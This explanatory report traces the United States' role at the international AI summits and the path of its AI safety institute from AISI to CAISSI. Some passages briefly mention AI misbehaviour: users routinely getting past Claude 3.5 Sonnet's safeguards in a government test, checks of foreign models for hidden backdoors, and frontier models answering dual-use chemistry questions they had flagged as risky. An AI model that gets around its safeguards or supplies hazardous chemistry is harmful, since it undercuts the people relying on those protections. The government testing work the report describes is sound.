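# The United States at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

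## Harris and Raimondo at Bletchley Park, November 2023

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no founding treaty. The host government chooses the theme and the guests, and participating governments may endorse or refuse a non-binding summit declaration.

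The American position has been particularly important because most leading AI companies are American. President Biden's officials used the summits to lead joint work on AI safety. President Trump's officials have used them to reject global governance of AI, meaning rules or oversight by international bodies, and to promote American exports.

### Why Britain called the first summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 during a visit to the White House. Days earlier, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter asking regulators to treat the risk of extinction from AI like that of a pandemic or a nuclear war. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), many researchers and campaigners suspected that Sunak was holding the summit to court technology companies, and thought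 that talk of superintelligence would distract lawmakers from harms already under way.

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped organise the summit for Sunak, explained its timing to members of parliament a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment, and neither governments nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

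The summit therefore focused on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the term for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Because that standard rises as the technology improves, a model that qualified in 2023 might not qualify a year later.

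Twenty-eight countries, including the host, and the European Union took part. Sunak invited China, which sent a vice-minister. On the second day, ministers from all the countries met in one track, while Sunak chaired another for close partners and AI companies, without China. Clifford told the committee that this had always been the plan. He said that Chinese and western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that the second track dealt with intrusive security testing.

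### The American delegation and Biden's executive order

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States in place of President Biden. She spent the opening day, 1 November, in London, where she gave a policy speech at the American embassy, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at Bletchley Park. Harris joined the summit on 2 November for the leaders' sessions. Her national security adviser, Phil Gordon, was also on the trip.

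They arrived just after Biden had signed an executive order on AI, on 30 October. A president cannot make new law this way, but he can tell departments and agencies how to use the powers that Congress has already given them. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence, to make developers of advanced models notify the government and share information about their safety testing. Many leading companies had agreed to this voluntarily that summer, notes Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder?*, so the main change was that they now had to do it. Nover also quotes critics from two directions: Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress regretted that Biden had not banned harmful uses in federal law enforcement, and Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center feared unexpected scrutiny for smaller and open-source developers. (Trump revoked the order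 in January 2025.)

Harris had some influence on the order's timing. Officials told Politico that she had pressed colleagues for a timetable so that she would have a finished order to take abroad. Her aides said she meant to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. The Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024) reproduces the full article.

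### Harris's speech in London

Harris spoke for about fifteen minutes to some 250 guests, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). She began by accepting the premise of Sunak's summit. She said AI could enable cyberattacks on a new scale or help someone make biological weapons that endanger millions. People call such threats existential because they could end humanity, she said, and they "demand global action".

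She then asked her audience to apply the same word to harms that were already happening. The text is in Harris (2023), *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and it has four examples:

- an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images
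- a young father in prison because biased facial recognition wrongly identified him
- people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled disinformation

Harris asked whether the harm in the first example was not existential for the man, and she asked the same about the woman, the father's family and democracy. She concluded that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

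Harris's use of "existential" is a stretch if taken literally. Losing a healthcare plan can ruin a life, but it is different in kind from human extinction. Her argument works better as one about priorities. She did not ask anyone to drop the catastrophic risks, but a government that reserves the word "safety" for catastrophes may neglect people whom AI is already hurting.

Clifford thought the contrast between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training much more powerful models. He also told the committee that the summit had covered bias. In one session, British researchers had shown a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. But he conceded that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and that governments had not settled whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

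Harris also rejected what she called the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies. She described the companies' voluntary commitments as a first step and called for legislation that would strengthen safety without stifling innovation, but gave no example of such a law.

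The announcements that came with the speech were more specific. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) has the details of the main four:

- **The US AI Safety Institute (AISI).** This was the American safety institute, a government body to test advanced models and study their risks. It would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department.
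- **Draft guidance on the government's own use of AI.** The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, opened a draft for public comment. Agencies would have to assess the effects of their AI systems, monitor the risks and offer people ways to appeal.
- **The declaration on military AI.** Thirty countries had joined a political declaration that the United States had launched in February 2023, with norms such as legal review, rigorous testing and compliance with international humanitarian law. Most were European; Japan, Singapore, Australia and Morocco were among the others. China and India were not on the list.
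- **Philanthropic funding.** Ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, had together committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest.

### Raimondo and the safety institute

Raimondo announced the same institute at Bletchley Park on the same day, and her emphasis was closer to Sunak's. *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023) is about the "unique dangers of the most advanced AI", whether from misuse or from systems that do not behave as their makers intend. The institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and provide environments for evaluating frontier models. A consortium would bring in universities, companies and non-profits. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," she told the audience, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters.

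The White House had also asked the institute to write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it) and discrimination by algorithms. On paper, one small body inside a standards agency would serve both Raimondo's frontier agenda and Harris's concern with the full spectrum of AI risks.

Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the safety institute that Sunak had announced the week before. She also spoke of sharing information and doing joint research with other countries, and "ultimately policy alignment across the globe on advanced AI". She drew a comparison with the nuclear age, when rival superpowers worked out global mechanisms of assurance. But she also said "we will compete as nations", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

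### What the United States signed

The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, agreeing with China and the other participants that frontier models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories said such harm could come from intentional misuse or from a failure to keep a model aligned with human intent. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They accepted that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

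The declaration also covers Harris's concerns. The signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues that needed attention and called all of them "critically important". But the only agenda they set out in any detail was for frontier risk. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop policies in each country to deal with them.

The American government also accepted that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation, and that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for its safety. It agreed to support an international research network and to keep meeting. None of this required a change in American law. The signatories wrote that countries could differ according to their circumstances and legal systems, and should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate"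 approach to regulation. When an MP asked Clifford whether the declaration was binding, he replied that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

On the second day, the United States, nine other countries and the European Union reached a more practical agreement with the main AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Each government would oversee models developed within its borders, which suited the United States, home to most of the companies at the meeting. This agreement was also voluntary, and Clifford admitted that in theory the parties could "walk away from it tomorrow". Separately, all the countries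 at the summit backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

Harris attended two closed sessions that day, one with other leaders and another that also included executives and civil society groups. Reporters saw her sit down at Sunak's right but did not hear her speak. A White House official told them she would again make the "full spectrum" case and urge companies to put the public ahead of profit, according to notes in Green (2023), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*.

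Afterwards Harris said that the American voice had been "significant", particularly in securing a place for civil society. This has some support, since a person familiar with the effort told ITPro Today's reporter that her office had helped to get civil society leaders invited. Her influence on the substance is harder to establish. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that many participants wanted governments to tackle present harms and frontier risks together, but Sunak had made much the same point in a speech on 26 October, before Harris arrived.

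### Did Washington upstage its host?

"The US definitely cut across the summit," Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg. He called the timing insensitive, because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) reported that Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the US embassy on the opening day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. It quoted Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London firm Builder.ai, as saying that this "undermines the core focus here".

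British officials denied any rift. One told Bloomberg that the Americans had told London about their institute months before, and that the two sides had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. A source in the technology department told Reuters that the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, though "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early". Sunak said he was pleased that Biden and Harris had chosen that moment for the order and the speech.

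These replies account for the institute better than for the speech. Advance notice of a new American body does not explain why Harris launched it in a separate speech in London. Bloomberg reported that she did so to get more press attention, and her aides' talk of a blueprint for other countries also suggests that motive.

The criticism reached Parliament the following week, in a form more awkward for Sunak's government. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee questioning Clifford, pointed out that American officials were preparing technical guidance for regulators and detailed rules for federal agencies. He said Britain was "already behind". Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, disagreed, saying that Britain was moving very quickly on safety. The two men were largely judging progress by different measures. Britain had a team at work with £100 million over two financial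 years, and three leading laboratories had agreed in principle to give access to their models. Biden had legal powers over the companies, most of which were American.

Raimondo kept her promise of a partnership. At the beginning of April, seven weeks before the next summit opened in Seoul, Claims Journal (2024) reported that she and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had signed an agreement in Washington to develop tests for advanced models together.

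## Raimondo's network of safety institutes, Seoul and San Francisco, 2024

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the United States endorsed two texts on the first day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the same eleven signatories for both: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was not among them.

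The Seoul Declaration mostly repeated what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. The signatories added that their approaches to governing AI should be interoperable, so that one country's rules could work alongside another's. They also promised to "actively include" a wider range of people in their discussions. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had called the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity", and many had complained that it excluded workers and others directly affected by AI.

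The other text, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, mattered more to American plans. In it, the same governments agreed that their publicly backed research institutes would coordinate technical work. On 22 May ministers from a larger group of countries, again including the United States, adopted another statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity.

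### A strategy for the American institute

As the summit opened, Raimondo published a nine-page strategic vision for AISI, the American safety institute. Her department summarised it in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The vision starts from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Officials thought the science was weak because frontier AI had no standard metrics and the methods for testing it were underdeveloped.

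AISI's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and communities working on the subject. Its staff would test advanced models for present and emerging risks, write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing those risks, and conduct and coordinate technical research.

"Safety fosters innovation," Raimondo said. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, explained in an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and adoption drives innovation. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, who quote her in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), compare safety work to the brakes on a car, without which people would drive much more slowly. They also point to the federal agency that crash-tests new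 cars and rates them out of five stars. Carmakers advertise good ratings, which gives them a commercial reason to build safer cars.

The crash-test comparison only works if the government publishes the test results. Buyers can reward a safer car because the rating is public and easy to understand. A developer whose model did well in a confidential test would gain much less from it.

### How the network was meant to work

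Raimondo also announced that AISI would help launch what became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI already had separate arrangements with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European Commission's AI Office. Raimondo wanted to bring them together in a single group, which would meet near San Francisco later that year. She said she wanted "the rules of the road on AI" to be written by societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust.

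In September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All but Kenya had signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had also signed there but were not on the final list.

According to CSIS, the network's established institutes typically had 20 to 30 staff and about $10 million a year, while the British one had about $65 million. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. Only the European AI Office had regulatory powers. Under the Statement of Intent, the members' joint work "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and resources, agreeing on best practices, and exchanging or jointly developing tests.

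The argument for common tests is that a developer usually offers the same AI model in many countries, and if ten governments each measured safety differently, it would have to prove the same thing ten times. The cost might keep smaller companies out of some markets. With a common method, governments could still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they would measure it on the same scale. The institutes would also save money by not duplicating one another's research.

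American companies had the most to gain from the network. Under the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office had to prepare codes of practice for frontier developers by May 2025, and almost all of those developers were American. Allen and Adamson argued that working alongside the AI Office in the network would let American officials influence the norms that Europe might apply to these companies. In its fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the Biden administration similarly said it hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Protecting American companies from awkward foreign rules was already one of the network's purposes before Trump returned to office.

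### Doubts about mandate, money and access

Allen and Adamson supported the network but worried that it had no specific goals, deadlines or leadership structure. They wanted members to pick a few achievable projects, publish a research agenda and meet about every six months. They thought that influence should follow contribution, so that the countries putting in the most money and expertise would have the most say. The United States should aspire to lead, they wrote, but should commit enough resources to deserve it. On membership they were torn. More developing countries would bring useful knowledge of risks that the founders had missed, but members without technical staff could slow everyone down. They suggested asking applicants to show a minimum level of expertise, with looser partnerships for the rest. (Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in how governments test AI, helped fund their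 paper.)

Even the American institute's funding was uncertain. The administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for AISI and related work in fiscal year 2025. Congress had not established the institute in law, so a new president could change or close it. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year.

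The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised the more basic objection that the British safety institute could test a model only if the company agreed, Computer Weekly reported during the Seoul summit. Many evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace researchers that existing tests suited companies better than regulators or the public, because companies prioritized performance and problems that might damage their reputations. The objection about access applied to AISI too, since it also relied on voluntary agreements. A network could make the institutes' tests more consistent but could not force a company to hand over a model.

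### The San Francisco meeting

The network met for the first time on 20 and 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump beat Harris in the presidential election. AISI might not survive the change of administration, and Time magazine reported that the effect of Trump's victory on the institute was unclear.

Raimondo still argued that advancing AI was right, but that advancing as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences, isn't the smart thing to do". She gave the delegates two principles: do not release models that will endanger people, and make sure that AI serves people rather than the reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the administration had, telling the meeting that testing of advanced models should be mandatory. He added that governments would have to be careful about how they did it.

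The network met amid US rivalry with China, which was not a member. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not write the rules. The day before the meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities at every mental task.

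The members made the United States the network's first chair and agreed on a mission statement. They described the network as a forum for technical experts to work towards a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. These criteria are sensible, but they don't set a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

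Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images of children and impersonation scams. The American development agency USAID designated $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund and the Omidyar Network offered $1.25 million between them. The total is right if it includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. It also overstates the funding for synthetic content, because that was only one part of the safe and responsible AI work in partner countries that USAID's share was meant to support.

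### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had also run a trial of joint testing, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In October and November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They wanted to see whether three institutes would get the same results, not whether the model was dangerous, so they used public benchmarks, at least two of which were probably too easy for current models.

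The institutes' results did not match at first. All three gave the model school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, with eight worked examples showing how to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by more than six percentage points. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams traced the gaps to limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was almost identical to the American one.

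| Benchmark | United States | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics, % correct | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| SQuAD2.0: reading comprehension, F1 score | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text does not answer, to test whether the model will make something up. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The Americans spent longer refining theirs and told the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. The American F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, was more than nine points above the British one. A regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have approved the model on the American score but not on the British one.

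The Americans also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, and the members concluded that native speakers should help design future tests.

The exercise was modest, but it made a good case for the network. If three well-equipped institutes could disagree about school mathematics, they were unlikely to agree on harder questions, such as whether a model would help someone make a weapon, without first agreeing on methods.

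AISI was doing more sensitive work outside the network. That week, AISI and its British counterpart published early findings from a pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that users could "routinely" get around the model's safeguards. AISI also set up the TRAINS taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to test models for national security risks.

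### From AISI to CAISI

Trump kept the institute but changed its name and mission. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, his commerce secretary, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) preserved much of the institute's earlier work. CAISI would stay within NIST and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and test models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine AI from rival countries for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and compare U.S. progress with that of competitors. Abroad,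 it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw its priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

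MacKenzie's reading fits the testing work better. The TRAINS taskforce kept growing under CAISI, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and CAISI signed new testing agreements with developers in 2026. Carvao's reading fits the international work better. Raimondo's department had wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules by agreeing on common methods with allies, whereas Lutnick explicitly made resisting foreign regulation part of CAISI's job.

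### The network under British coordination

The network also dropped "safety" from its name. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. At the meeting, they confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same, but they narrowed the network's stated purpose to the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

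The United States was the network's first chair, and Britain has coordinated it since December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published after the San Diego meeting, names Britain as the new Network Coordinator, and the British institute described itself as coordinator again in early 2026. American officials did not contradict this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) refers to CAISI's "participation" and its hosting in San Diego. However, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes CAISI as still convening the network in March 2026.

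The Americans said in the same announcement that CAISI's continued participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests.

The technical work followed on from the 2024 trial. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much to publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, or on how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and software, rather than the model alone.

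Later in 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which is for outside organisations that test AI. The United States had given up the chair, but according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to testing.

### The American institute in late 2026

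By late October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In April 2026 the government hired a director to lead the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST then served as acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

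Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Some critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

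The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. This weakens the old argument that safety testing builds trust, since results the public never sees cannot reassure it. The centre still issues guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

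It also helped Scale AI develop DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), in most cases the models answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dual-use.

Congress has been slower to establish the centre in law. The companies had asked it to do so by the end of 2024. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

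## Vance's speech and the unsigned declaration in Paris, 2025

The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. On his first day back he had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement for developers of advanced models. Three days later he signed his own order, which committed the United States to "sustain and enhance" its dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

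The French hosts had also moved away from safety before any American official spoke. President Emmanuel Macron called his event the AI Action Summit and wanted it to convey optimism, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. It drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Sunak had capped Bletchley Park at 100 people. Macron also announced that France had secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for him, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. In Seoul, governments had agreed to work out when a frontier model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. France's 30 January draft of the Paris declaration contained nothing on the subject, according to Transformer's *Leaked*, which reproduces the draft.

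### The delegation

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation on his first foreign trip in office. An spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) confirmed that the delegation included Lynne Parker, the office's principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI.

The evidence that the administration left staff of the US AI Safety Institute out of its delegation comes from anonymous sources. *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (Reuters, 2025) cites three people who said that no technical staff from the institute would attend. Two of them, who were close to the planning, said the administration had cancelled trips by Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including representatives of the institute. The two departments and the institute did not immediately respond. If the sources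 were right, the Commerce Department, which had led the American work at Bletchley Park and Seoul, had no part in Paris.

### Vance's four claims

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February, with Macron and the summit's co-host, Narendra Modi of India, in the audience. The transcript is in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Vance began by saying that the administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries. His reason was that the country already had the whole AI stack, from chip design to algorithms and applications. He expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028, and he credited this to light regulation. He also promised that the most powerful systems would run on chips designed and manufactured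 in America. Manufacturing them there was still an ambition, since most advanced AI chips were then made in Taiwan.

Vance then said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He compared AI to the steam engine and said that a new industrial revolution would never come if rules deterred innovators from taking risks. He added that companies with an established lead were very often the ones demanding the strictest rules. When such a company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

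This argument usually rests on compliance costs. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may not be able to. But legislators can write rules that apply only to the largest developers. Biden's reporting requirement covered models trained with far more computing power than the "grad students" in Vance's speech could have bought.

Vance took his examples of bad regulation from Europe. He said the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He distinguished protecting a child from a predator from keeping an adult from an opinion that the government disliked. He also said the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users. He did not name the EU's AI Act, although its first bans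 had taken effect nine days earlier. His examples concerned online speech and personal data, and he left his audience to infer that AI rules would have the same effect. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Third, Vance claimed that AI must remain free from ideological bias. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American systems would be free of such bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech, but he did not explain how the government could keep that promise without regulating the private companies that build them.

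Finally, he promised that AI would benefit workers. He argued that almost all of its immediate uses, from law to manufacturing, would supplement people's work, and he expected this to raise wages and make communities safer. He said schools would teach students to supervise AI tools and workers would have "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions. His least guarded prediction was that AI "will never replace human beings," and he offered little evidence for it.

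Vance also warned the other governments against buying from authoritarian regimes. He did not name China, but he spoke of cheap, subsidised CCTV and 5G equipment and said that partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shocked Silicon Valley with a model that performed well at an apparently much lower cost. Countries now had a plausible alternative to American AI, and Vance was trying to persuade them that the savings were not worth depending on an authoritarian government.

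### What he said about safety

Near the start of his speech, Vance said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety." He later said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He ended by saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

Vance ranked safety below opportunity but did not deny the risks outright. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, similarly said that Vance had sought to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

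Most of the dangers Vance acknowledged came from hostile states. He said that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and he promised to keep them from gaining capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. He did not mention that an AI system might do harm in anyone's hands because its makers cannot control it, although the United States had accepted at Bletchley Park that such a failure could be catastrophic.

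### What the declaration contained

The summit declaration was called the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with the list of signatories, who set themselves six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
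- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that improve work and labour markets
- making it sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing cooperation "to promote coordination in international governance"

The declaration's practical measures were modest. Some signatories launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories as a group welcomed an observatory on the energy use of AI and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They reaffirmed their support for two planned United Nations bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies and governments had made there, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. Digital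 Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note limiting the declaration to civil uses of AI.

The Canadian list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories; the French president's office had said that more might join. China and India signed, as did every member of Raimondo's network of safety institutes except the United States and Britain. The United States had recruited its partners in the network only months before.

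### Why the United States refused

The American government gave no official reason for not signing the declaration. The Law Gazette reported that it declined to set out its objections, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. Accounts of its reasons come from other delegations and the press.

An official from a signatory country who attended the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The report, reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, connects this with the declaration's priority on international governance. Heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites Politico for a different objection, to the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS reported both objections, as well as objections to references to diversity and the environment.

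These accounts are compatible, and all of the disputed language is in the declaration. A third account, from the Brussels-based European Policy Centre, is harder to accept in full. Its paper *The Paris Summit* says the Americans objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The declaration mentions the environment and the UN, but neither it nor the January draft mentions existential risk. The Americans may have raised existential risk over some other draft, but it cannot explain why they refused to sign the final one.

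Some people had predicted the refusal from the wording alone. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, told Transformer before the summit that signing a text like the draft would not be in the new administration's interests. Other observers explained the refusal by pointing to the speech. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) presented it alongside Vance's warning about excessive regulation, and a commentator for Worldcrunch concluded that the problem was the "worldview" rather than the language. That inference is reasonable, but the declaration was non-binding and would not have imposed any of the regulation Vance complained about.

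The two countries also stayed out of agreements on military AI and algorithmic bias, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Britain's different reason

Twycross (2025), a British government minister, explained why Britain had not signed in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but had not found "enough practical clarity on global governance" in it, or an adequate answer to "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

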